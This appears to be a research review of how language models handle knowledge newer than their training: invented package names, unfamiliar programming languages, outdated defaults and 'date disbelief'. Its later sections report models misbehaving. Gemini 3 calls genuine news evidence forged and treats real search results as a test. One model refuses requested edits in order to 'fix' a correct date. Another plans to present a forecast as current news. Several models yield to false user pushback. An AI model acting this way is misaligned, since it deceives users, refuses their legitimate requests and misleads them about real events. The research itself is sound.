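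Models invent whole packages too. In the study Spracklen led, 16 models wrote 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov asked five newer models the same questions, about 40,000 each, in April 2026. Churilov later checked the names against the live Python and JavaScript registries twice, at least 12 hours apart, using two kinds of lookup each time. Packages that appeared only after the model named them still counted as invented.

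The rates ranged from 3.6 percent of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8 percent, so the old gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level. But the commercial models were no better than the best of 2024. None of the five models could look anything up, and a coding tool that can search the registry should do better.

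The invented names follow patterns. All five models made up the same 104 names, which would be very unlikely if they were choosing at random. Of those names, 54 were one character away from a real package's name, and these accounted for 58 percent of the models' mentions of the 104. Some of these similarities must be chance, because the two registries together hold about five million names.

Churilov suggests two reasons for the agreement but could not separate them. One is that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and companies train their models on much the same tutorials. The other is that models extend naming conventions too far, as with `@ember/service`. The second reason might help explain why all five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. Python package names mix dashes, underscores and dots, and the name a programmer installs can differ from the name in the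 code. For instance, a programmer installs PyYAML but imports `yaml`.

Attackers can register an invented name and use it to distribute malware. Churilov found that this had happened to one name after the models suggested it.

Churilov's questions were not about new packages, and most of them were at least two years old. The results are still relevant to post-cutoff subjects because a model knows no more about a package it never learned than about one that didn't exist during training. In both cases it has to produce a name, and it can always form one from the naming conventions it knows.

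### Programming languages the models barely know

A new programming language is a harder test, because the model has to get every line of notation right. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested models on Gleam, which had its first stable release in March 2024, and MoonBit, whose compiler became available that December. They translated 736 small programming problems into both languages and also set them in seven established ones. Four models attempted each problem ten times, without documentation. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

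| Languages | Pass rate, all problems | Average | Pass rate, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 59–97% | 79% | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 27–87% | 62% | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 0–20% | 9% | 0–1% |

The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models, all well behind today's, so their scores are out of date, but the kind of failure is more informative. In Gleam and MoonBit, most failed programs had syntax errors, from about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures to 90 percent of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the established languages, that share was typically under 10 percent, except in Java, where it was about 30 percent.

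*CangjieBench* (2026) found syntax from other languages in about 83 percent of the failed programs that GPT-5 wrote in Cangjie without reference material. This is evidence that the model took its grammar from elsewhere, which a grammar error alone would not show. GPT-5 wrote Python's `for i in range(n)` instead of Cangjie's `for (i in 0..n)`. It also left out the parentheses that Cangjie requires around a condition, and wrote small inline functions with vertical bars, as Rust does.

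Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three other models on Cangjie in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*. They recorded how many programs compiled, meaning Cangjie's own tools accepted them, and how many were correct.

| Model | Compiled, from a description | Correct, from a description | Correct, translated from Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
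| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.7% | 45.2% | 33.9% |

About nine in ten of the Claude programs that compiled were also correct. Claude carries over the method for solving a problem from other languages almost intact but gets the notation wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year after Cangjie and had probably seen some of it in training, so its score likely reflects a little knowledge of the language as well as better guessing.

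The problems in the Java column were different from those given as descriptions and may have been harder, so the column doesn't establish that a page of Java in the prompt pulls the model toward Java. On another set, which drew on the same original problems as the descriptions, Qwen3-Max scored 7.1 percent translating from Java, close to its 7.7 percent from descriptions.

*CangjieBench* has somewhat better evidence that the prompt matters. A grammar reference reduced the foreign syntax, and many of the remaining errors were calls to functions Cangjie doesn't have. These library errors made up 42.4 percent of GPT-5's failures when it translated Python and 34.6 percent when it worked from a description. With Python code in the prompt, the model borrowed more Python function names.

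### When borrowing works

Borrowing is often right, because people who design languages and libraries copy what newcomers already know to make them feel at home. Google could have renamed `generate_content`, for example, but kept it. Programmers make the same kind of guesses when they meet a new library. A draft that is mostly right can be more useful than an answer that the model doesn't know, as long as someone runs the draft before relying on it.

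Giagnorio and colleagues give an example of successful borrowing, a problem that asks for a MoonBit function to compute the volume of a cube. The prompt includes the function's first line, `fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int`, which closely resembles Rust. The model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which is valid in Java, Rust and MoonBit. Most of the passes in the new languages came from problems this simple. On the hardest set, the models had to use many more features of each language, and almost nothing passed.

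Their results for Lua and R also suggest that resemblance helps. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, has about 517,000 projects in Lua and 981,000 in R, so the models should have seen more R. But they did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua resembles Python. A comparison of two languages can't settle that, since Lua is also very small and there is less to get wrong.

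The results in *DSL-Bench* are less favorable. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on 18 specialized languages, each made for one kind of work, and estimated how closely each language resembles common code on the surface. Resemblance was only weakly related to success. On average, the languages' own tools accepted 31.4 percent of the programs, but only 11.6 percent did what the task required. Five of the models were fairly small open ones, and 18 languages are few for a correlation, so I would put more weight on the individual cases.

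The clearest pair is Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital circuits, and Verilog-A, which they use for analog ones. The two languages share their module declarations and much of their punctuation. The models wrote correct Verilog 42.4 percent of the time, among the best results in the study, but did much worse with Verilog-A. Digital circuits move between discrete states, while analog circuits obey physical relationships that hold continuously, so a program can look like good Verilog throughout and still not describe a working analog circuit.

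Models did even worse at writing robot behavior trees, which set out what a robot should try and in what order. Programmers write these trees in XML, one of the most familiar notations, but only 0.73 percent of the models' attempts were correct. Many of the others were valid XML with the steps arranged incorrectly.

When a model bases an answer about something new on something familiar, the answer is right if the two agree on every point it uses. Borrowing works better when the task is short and uses few points, or when the prompt already supplies the unfamiliar part, as the cube problem did. For code, the two must match in behavior as well as notation. Borrowing from something similar causes fewer mistakes than borrowing from something less similar, but those mistakes can be harder to detect, because a compiler that immediately rejects notation it doesn't recognize may never catch a familiar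 setting whose effect has changed.

### Tracing an error to its source

A user can often find the source of a wrong answer by checking whether it would have been correct in a related system. They can run a line of code with the old library or in a similar language, or compare a claim about a standard or institution with the previous edition or a comparable body's rules.

| Wrong answer | Where it would be correct | Likely source |
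|---|---|---|
| `genai.GenerativeModel(...)` with `google-genai` | `google-generativeai` | Earlier version |
| `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders` | Older LangChain | Earlier version |
| `for i in range(n)` in Cangjie | Python | Another language |
| Installing `@ember/service` | As an import inside Ember code | Naming convention |
| `OpenAIGym` from `openai` | Nowhere | Possibly a blend of real names |

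The last of these may combine two real things, since OpenAI once published a toolkit called Gym as a separate library.

A user who knows the source of an error can tell what else to check. If one line comes from `google-generativeai`, the lines around it probably do too, and the migration guide lists their replacements. If a Cangjie program contains a Python loop, its function names are worth checking too. If an error wouldn't be correct in any other library or language, the user has to check each name separately.

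A match in this check doesn't always identify one source, because a short line such as `return l * l * l;` can be valid in several languages. The check also can't be done on old systems that no longer run. Nobody can test `gemini-pro` against Google's service now, for example, so only dated documentation can show that the name used to work.

An answer that matches an earlier version also doesn't show whether the model had learned the current one. GPT-5.2 had clearly learned about part of LangChain's reorganization, and it may have learned about the rest without using it in its answer.

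## Why models give the old answer when they know the new one

When a model gives an outdated answer, a researcher can check whether it has also learned the current one by repeating the question with a hint that doesn't contain the answer. *ViAdminShift* applies this test to the 2025 redrawing of Vietnam's provinces, which changed thousands of facts at once.

### One address on two maps

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam went from 63 provinces to 34. Eleven stayed as they were, and the other 52 merged into 23. The reform also abolished all 696 districts and cut the number of wards and communes from 10,035 to 3,321.

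In one benchmark item, the model has to update an old address in Bình Dương province. The address has a house number and a hamlet that the researchers made up, followed by a real commune, Bình Mỹ, and a real district, Bắc Tân Uyên. Bình Dương has since merged into Ho Chi Minh City, which ranks as a province. The district no longer exists, and Bình Mỹ is now part of a ward called Bình Cơ, so the current address ends in "Bình Cơ ward, Ho Chi Minh City".

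A model can know some of a reform's changes and not others. The researchers asked GPT-6 which province-level unit each of 29 absorbed provinces now belongs to, and it was right all 29 times without a hint. When they asked about a ward in one of those provinces, it usually gave the old province. When they asked for the new ward and mentioned the reform, it was right only 40 percent of the time. With the Bình Mỹ address, a model like GPT-6 might know the new province without using it and not know the new ward at all, in which case a reminder would fix only the province.

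### The same question with and without a hint

The main test asked which province an old ward is in. Each question had three versions, identical except for the opening words: one had no hint, one began with "as of" and a month after the reform, and one began with "after the 2025 reorganization". For nearly every question whose answer changed, the benchmark stores both the old and new answers, so the scoring can separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Places that the reform didn't change serve as controls. If a hint makes a model put those in a different province too, the model is guessing from the hint.

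The researchers counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province for at least half the wards when the question named the reform. Of the 67 models they tested, 20 passed. Two more reached that level in runs the researchers threw out because too many answers were empty, so the true number may be higher.

With no hint, 14 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of the wards. When given a date, six models gave the new province every time, and 17 of the 19 that the researchers reached through an online API improved by at least 30 percentage points. The date contains no information about provinces or a reform, so it can't have supplied the answer. It helped Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 least, and they rose only to 20 and 14 percent.

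An answer counts as right only if it gives the new province and leaves out the old one, so these scores understate how often some models give the new province. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2 percent with no hint, but 86 percent of its answers mentioned the new province, usually in a note after the old one. A person would see the note, but a program that reads only the first name would miss it. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province for every ward, even though the service it ran on had apparently supplied the date.

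Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, gave only the new province about half the time without a hint, while the seven other Claude models that knew about the reform did so at most 10 percent of the time. But when the question named the ward and its district and left out the old province, 19 of the 20 models scored 11 percent or less. Since the old province wasn't in the question for them to copy, the models must have recalled it from training.

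The controls also showed two problems with the hints. MiniMax-M3 didn't pass the knowledge threshold, yet its score rose from 0 to 43 percent when the question named the reform, probably because it guessed which neighbor each province had merged with. It scored 8 percent or less when given only a date, so the date is the fairer hint. Both hints also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to answer as if wards that hadn't moved had done so, which cut their accuracy on those wards by 18 to 21 points.

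### Where the date goes

Some providers insert today's date into the system prompt, so it matters whether a date there is enough to stop models from giving only the old answer. The researchers compared different positions for the date, using 80 old wards named without their province. With no date anywhere, the models gave only the old province 78 to 100 percent of the time. The table shows how often they still did so with a date.

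| Position of the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is ..." in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Result of a date tool | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna, when told to call the tool |
| "As of ..." in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

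With reasoning off, putting a date in the system prompt did little to reduce outdated answers for most models, but switching to "as of" wording in the question cut GPT-6's outdated answers by 74 points. With reasoning on, the "as of" wording eliminated outdated answers for nearly every model.

The wording changed along with the position, so the researchers also swapped the two phrases. "Today is" in the question helped six of the eight models, but "as of" in the system prompt helped only three, so position seems to matter more than wording. One explanation the researchers suggest, but haven't directly tested, is that a date in the system prompt sets the time of the conversation, while a date in the question sets the period being asked about. This fits the earlier finding that small models could repeat the year in their system prompt but still used verbs that implied it was the year their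 training data ended.

Models also rarely used the date tool. With reasoning off and no instruction to call it, five of six models never did. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions and still gave the old province every time.

Reasoning alone doesn't stop models from defaulting to the old answer. With no hint, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone 51 percent of the time without reasoning and 9 percent with it. In another 42 percent of its answers with reasoning, it named both provinces and put the old one first. But on questions that included a date, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 20 to 94 percent with reasoning. Reasoning may help a model apply a hint more than it helps the model recognize that it needs one.

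Text that users never see can strongly affect which answer a model gives. Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, has a chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each conversation, that contains its cutoff and today's date. When the question included the old province, the model gave the new province alone for 55 percent of the wards with that template, but for only 9 percent without the date and cutoff. With a date from before the reform, it gave only the old province 99 percent of the time.

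The easiest fix for a user is to write "as of November 2026" in the question. Anyone running an address service on Kimi-K3 or GLM-5.3 would also have to check the places that didn't change.

### When the old answer is a fair reading

Bắc Tân Uyên district no longer exists. Someone who types its name may be copying from an old deed and want to know where it was at the time, in which case "Bình Dương" is a reasonable reply.

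To check this, the researchers asked about wards by their post-reform names and left out the abolished districts. Of these names, 120 had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 percent of them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of their answers and almost never gave the old one alone.

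When the question left the province out, the same two Claude models gave only the old province for 85 to 96 percent of old addresses. They appear to match the map to the kind of address in the question, so the objection partly holds for them, but it doesn't explain the answers from DeepSeek or Haiku 5.5. Even a literal reading of the question can leave the user with an outdated address unless the model mentions the change.

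Adding one word to a question can make it clear that the user wants the current province. When the question didn't mention the old province, "currently" worked about as well as a date for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, which then put the new province first in at least 92 percent of answers. But when the question did mention the old province, even a meaningless filler phrase raised Opus 5.5's rate from 65 to 92 percent, so some of the improvement from a hint has nothing to do with time.

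These results come from template-based questions about one reform in one language. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces. When the researchers repeated some runs, overall scores moved by up to 10 points. They also designed the comparisons of date position after seeing their first results. The jump from almost nothing to 100 percent is far too big for that noise to explain, but small differences between models may not mean much.

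### Old libraries and old versions

Programmers see similar behavior, although it is often harder to show that the model knew the new answer. In the clearest case, Lin, Liu and Bao (*Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, 2026) collected 667 programming questions that people had originally answered using one of 20 now-obsolete Python libraries. They gave the questions to five models from around the time of GPT-4o and asked for up-to-date code. Among the answers that used either the old library or a known replacement, they counted how many used the replacement.

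The models chose the replacement about 84 percent of the time when a question only described the task, but about 55 percent of the time when it named the old library. The two groups contain different questions, so naming the old library may not explain the whole gap.

The other comparison kept the questions the same but added a warning to the prompt. `pytz` is a Python library for time zones, and newer versions of Python have a built-in alternative called `zoneinfo`. GPT-4o chose a replacement for `pytz` only 3 percent of the time. When the prompt said that `pytz` was deprecated, without saying what to use instead, it chose one every time. Across all 20 libraries, the same warning raised the models' rates from 69–78 percent to 90–98 percent. The models knew the replacements but didn't always use them without the warning. Whether GPT-4o was wrong to use `pytz` is debatable, because the library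 still works and a lot of existing code depends on it.

Version numbers are a less clear case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, had ten models write code for 1,000 tasks and label each library with a version. Each model's median choice was 9 to 31 months older than its training cutoff, depending on the model. The choices also clustered heavily on particular versions. For `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75 percent of the labels gave version 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases.

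The figures of 9 and 31 both rest on the models' self-reported cutoffs, which are unreliable. Measured from the cutoff OpenAI publishes, GPT-5.4's lag was about 16 months. A lag also doesn't show that a model knew a newer version, because the newer number may have appeared too rarely in its training data for the model to learn it.

Many of the versions the models chose had security flaws, and depending on the model, 72 to 91 percent of those flaws were public before its training cutoff. When Wang and colleagues told the models to avoid versions with known flaws, the share of vulnerable versions fell by about two percentage points at best, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 39 to 47 percent. The instruction probably fails because the model would have to connect each version number to the flaws reported in it, which Wang and colleagues think models can't do reliably from memory.

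Coding agents can avoid the problem if they look up versions. In *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent. Neither did so for packages from the main Python and JavaScript registries, where the usual install command fetches the latest release.

GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, has no such command. Both agents wrote its version numbers from memory, and all 60 of their runs used outdated versions. They used `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, when the latest release was v7.0.1. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the models knew about the later versions, so the failures could come from ignorance or from defaulting to old versions despite knowing the new ones.

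Models sometimes choose an older version even after looking up the latest one. In one run, DeepSeek found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Sharma and colleagues also found cases where an agent deliberately chose an older version because other parts of the project needed it, so using an old version isn't always a mistake.

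Web code is a common source of complaints. Google Chrome's *Get started with Modern Web Guidance* warns that coding agents tend to use older JavaScript solutions where newer browser features work better. Viscomi (2026), in *Why Your Coding Agent Still Writes 2019 Web Code*, describes agents writing hundreds of lines for interface elements that browsers now provide. Both sources come from Google Chrome, which promotes a tool to fix the problem, and neither distinguishes between models that don't know the newer features and models that know them but don't use them. The old code generally still runs, so users have little reason to notice that it is outdated.

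### Law, health and safety rules

Outdated answers about law or medicine could do more harm than recommending an old time-zone library, but the evidence that models know the newer rules in those fields is much weaker.

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The model answered from older, less protective US standards. It didn't mention that the European Union set 15 as its limit in February 2024, or indicate that its information might be old. The answer is worrying, but it isn't an example of the old-version default, because the model probably never learned about the EU limit. The same researchers measured its cutoff at October 2023, four months before the limit was set. The right answer also depends on where the workers are, which the model would need to ask.

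In law, *ViAdminShift* cites a Vietnamese benchmark in which models picked outdated legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark's term for this is "recency blindness". Without a second version of each question that includes a hint, the results can't show whether the models had learned the newer laws.

Another test cited in *ViAdminShift*, evolveQA, uses updates from the World Health Organization and from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Models often picked the current answer from a list of options but gave an outdated one when they had to write it themselves. Some of the correct picks may be lucky guesses, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the current answer helped the model retrieve something it had learned.

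Models can keep giving old medical advice even when they are shown the new advice. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 real changes. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0 percent of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9 percent.

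Outdated advice probably accounts for less than half of that gap. In the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, the small Qwen3-4B, 41.5 percent of answers didn't fully apply the change, but only 5.9 percent kept outdated content. Other errors included leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of a recommendation. Outdated content appeared most often when a guideline changed the strength of its advice or the group of patients it covered, and least often when it added something new. A small change to a familiar rule may be easier to miss than a new rule.

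### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that the old answer appears in more of the training text. People wrote about Bình Dương province for years before it merged, and many of those pages are still online. This is also one reason a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for old library versions, which have had years to spread through documentation and other projects. It would explain why ten models from different companies converged on the same few releases.

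This is still an inference, because neither *ViAdminShift* nor Wang and colleagues examined the training data. None of the studies here ran a proper test, which would mean training copies of one model on different mixtures of old and new text and comparing how often each copy gave the old answer.

There is much better evidence that the wording of the question matters, because several experiments changed only the wording. Models are more likely to give the old answer when an address includes an abolished district or a request names an obsolete library, much as they use the old SDK when a request names an older Gemini model. Adding a date or a deprecation warning makes the old answer less likely. Wording can't be the whole cause, though, because DeepSeek gave the old province for most wards even when the question used their current names.

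Post-training could also be responsible, for example if developers train models on outdated example answers. But the preference exists before post-training. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. They excluded cases where a model couldn't produce the newer name even with a date in the question. In 4 to 10 percent of the remaining cases, the model favored the older name when the question gave no date and the newer name when it did.

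They also took a model's internal state at the last token of a dated question and copied it, at a single layer, into the same question without a date. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the newer name in 72 to 85 percent of cases. The newer name was available inside the model, and the date changed which of the two names the model gave.

Hossain and colleagues left out models with post-training, so their results don't show whether it makes the preference stronger or weaker. Finding out would require running the same test on one model before and after post-training. Their rates also aren't comparable with the Vietnamese ones, because Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities of two names, while *ViAdminShift* scored written answers.

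Developers may be able to make models default to the old answer less often. The recent Claude models Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 use the new Vietnamese map unprompted far more often than the other Claude models that know it. Anthropic may have changed its post-training, or the newer training data may contain more pages written after the reform. *ViAdminShift* leaves it to future work to test whether fine-tuning can change which map a model uses by default.

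## When models deny that something new is real

Date disbelief is treating a true current date, or true recent facts, as false, fictional or a test. It is the opposite of borrowing, in which a model treats something new as if it were familiar. Unlike a borrowing model, a model showing date disbelief detects that the prompt doesn't match what it learned, but it attributes the mismatch to the user, the clock or the source rather than to the age of its own knowledge.

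### Typing errors, bugs and hoaxes

Sometimes the model only "corrects" a name. In *Gemini DeepResearch has an information lag problem*, User1628 describes asking Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, to compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The tool replied that OpenAI had not released GPT-4.1 and used the older GPT-4o instead. It also often changed "o4-mini", then a new OpenAI model, to "4o-mini", an older one. Only the order of the first two characters differs, so the change looks like a typo correction. Later searches found both new models, but the tool kept to its original plan.

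A model can also mistake a correct date for a bug. In early 2026, raoul reported in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that Gemini did this when shown a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model tried to fix the date and would not make the changes raoul had asked for. A "fix" like this could do more harm than a wrong product name in a report because it could break working software.

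A model may tell the user that an event in the news never happened. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) points out that replies like these could lead people who have the facts right to believe they have been manipulated.

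### Gemini 3 and the present

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. When he told the model the date, it replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Then he realized he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With search on, the model accepted the date and apologized, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

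A model without search has some reason to be careful with screenshots, since anyone can forge one. Gemini 3 went well beyond caution and described signs of forgery in images that were presumably genuine.

Search doesn't always stop the doubt, though it may keep it out of the answer. In February 2026, jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, put four questions to Gemini 3 with search on and read the reasoning behind each reply:

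- **Who leads the Department of War?** The model correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, it had said that news from 2026 about a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire".
- **Which language models are at the frontier?** It described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, as speculative future models.
- **Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*?** It decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. It counted the true date in its prompt as further evidence of a test.
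- **What were the most surprising events of 2026 so far?** It considered a faulty system clock, then planned to write a forecast and present it as current news.

The last plan is the most worrying, because a forecast presented as news could include events that never happened. Still, jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it used extra time and tokens. Someone who read only the answers would miss most of the problem. A model that takes real events for a simulation might also act less carefully, which matters more for an agent that edits files than for a chatbot.

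Four questions from one user can't show how often this happens. A study of citations gives actual rates for a related mistake.

### Real papers that models call fabricated

Language models sometimes invent references, so conferences have begun to screen papers for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models do this screening. Each model received a citation's details, such as its title, authors, venue and year, and had to classify it as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The models couldn't look anything up. The table shows how often they flagged real papers as hallucinated.

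| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 23% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier (estimate) | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier (estimate) | 7% | 7% |

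GPT-5.1 flagged 56 percent of the real papers from 2024 and 99 percent of those from 2025, treating papers it didn't recognize as nonexistent.

A model's training cutoff only partly explains how often it flags recent papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have the same cutoff, but Flash flagged more than twice as many. Qwen3-235B did worse than either, although its cutoff is later. Changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than any single figure.

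The two Claude models might have seen the recent papers in training. To check, Kim and colleagues gave models the titles and years of 150 real recent papers and asked for the authors and venue. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84 percent of the papers for which it couldn't recall these details. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92 percent. A model may have seen a paper without being able to name its authors, so the test doesn't fully rule out memory, but it suggests that Opus 4.7 doesn't need to recognize a paper to accept it.

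Opus 4.7 wasn't accepting everything, either. It caught 72 percent of the hallucinated citations in the recent set, while GPT-5.1 caught 96 percent. GPT-5.1 looks better on that measure only until one counts the false alarms. Kim and colleagues take 2 percent as a realistic share of hallucinated citations at a conference. At that share, the fraction of GPT-5.1's flags that would be right is

(0.02 × 0.958) / (0.02 × 0.958 + 0.98 × 0.759) ≈ 0.025

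or about one in 40. For Opus 4.7 it is about one in six.

Models that grade other models' answers have a similar problem. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers gave such graders a changed answer key. The graders often relied on their own knowledge instead of the key, but this problem almost disappeared when the changed key agreed with what they knew. They could evidently follow a key, so the conflict caused the problem. A grader with an old training cutoff might therefore mark a correct, current answer as wrong even when the key includes it.

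### Where date disbelief comes from

An old training cutoff isn't enough by itself to make a model deny recent events, or every model would deny them equally often. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran training experiments to find out what else matters and published them in June 2026 as *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning).

The team measured date disbelief with 800 prompts that asked a model to summarize documents dated 2026. Another model checked each response, including the reasoning, for any doubt that the year was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed such doubt after supervised fine-tuning on Google's own data, but Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, showed none after fine-tuning on its own data.

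The researchers then took the version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training and fine-tuned several copies of it. Each copy trained on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data, but with replies from a different source. One copy learned from Olmo's original training replies, which two other companies' models had written. Others learned from replies by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Date disbelief persisted only in the copy that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

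All these copies had the same pre-training, and so the same gap in their knowledge of 2026. The difference must have come from the replies. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's replies at random, disbelief about the date rose smoothly as Gemini's share increased.

Next, the team looked for the replies responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the reply from Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. The team changed what the model learned from those prompts and left the rest unchanged.

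| Replies to the 734 date prompts | Replies to the other prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's | No, almost unchanged |

Gemini's replies to about 7 percent of the prompts were therefore enough to produce the behavior. Replacing them with Olmo's removed it, but deleting them hardly helped. Presumably, the Olmo replies showed the model how to handle a date normally, whereas deletion left it with no example to follow, so it learned the behavior from the rest of Gemini's replies. Van Adrichem and colleagues saw something similar when they removed every year from a small model's fine-tuning data and the model still settled on a single current year.

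It is still unclear how the remaining replies pass on the habit. They may contain mild versions of it that the filter missed. Or the model may infer what kind of assistant would write such replies and take on that assistant's other habits, including doubt about dates. DeepMind sees the smooth rise in the mixing experiment as mild evidence for the second explanation. In "subliminal learning", a model passes on traits through unrelated text to another model that started from the same weights. The results are evidence against this explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

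The experiments also don't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit. Training after supervised fine-tuning probably didn't add much. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same team found that Gemini models scored about the same on a range of safety tests after supervised fine-tuning as they did when finished. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other companies' models.

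A low score on the 800 prompts means that the model expressed no doubt about the date, but a model that ignored the date would also score low.

Other model families may do this too. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two Gemma models and Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models showed disbelief about the date, but not much more than Qwen did.

The practical lesson for developers is to replace bad examples instead of only filtering them out. DeepMind suggests getting one model to behave well, for instance through reinforcement learning, and then training others on its replies.

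### Telling a novelty from an invention

A model that believed every surprising claim would be no better. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several repeated the misinformation, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction. Deferring to the user would not solve the problem either. In research backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually dropped correct answers about the climate when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026).

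A model can reject some false claims about recent events using general knowledge. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used 240 invented claims about events that a model reported knowing nothing about. For each claim, the researchers asked the model what it could base a verdict on. It named general knowledge for 122 claims. For example, a model doesn't need to have heard of a particular World Economic Forum meeting to know that the organization doesn't implant microchips. For 108 others, the model reported no reliable basis. These are the model's own reports, but the division makes sense, because a model has grounds to doubt a claim that conflicts with something stable but not one that is merely unfamiliar.

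In the second case, "I can't tell" is a better answer than "that's false". Kim and colleagues tried to elicit it by reminding models in the prompt that their training data had a cutoff, and telling them to answer "uncertain" if a citation might be too recent or they couldn't recall it with confidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded sensibly, answering "uncertain" for 49 percent of the recent citations but only 9 percent of the older ones. GPT-5.1 no longer flagged any real recent papers, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94 percent of the recent citations, and it did the same for 53 percent of the older ones. Qwen3-235B was uncertain about nearly everything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still flagged 47 percent of the real recent papers on which it gave a verdict. The reminder made most of these models too cautious or left them not cautious enough, so it can't replace checking the citations.

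### With and without search

Turning on search ended Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3. Other users have seen a similar contrast between products. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer app but kept giving the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a coding agent invented links to support claims about a current war, while the consumer app found real ones.

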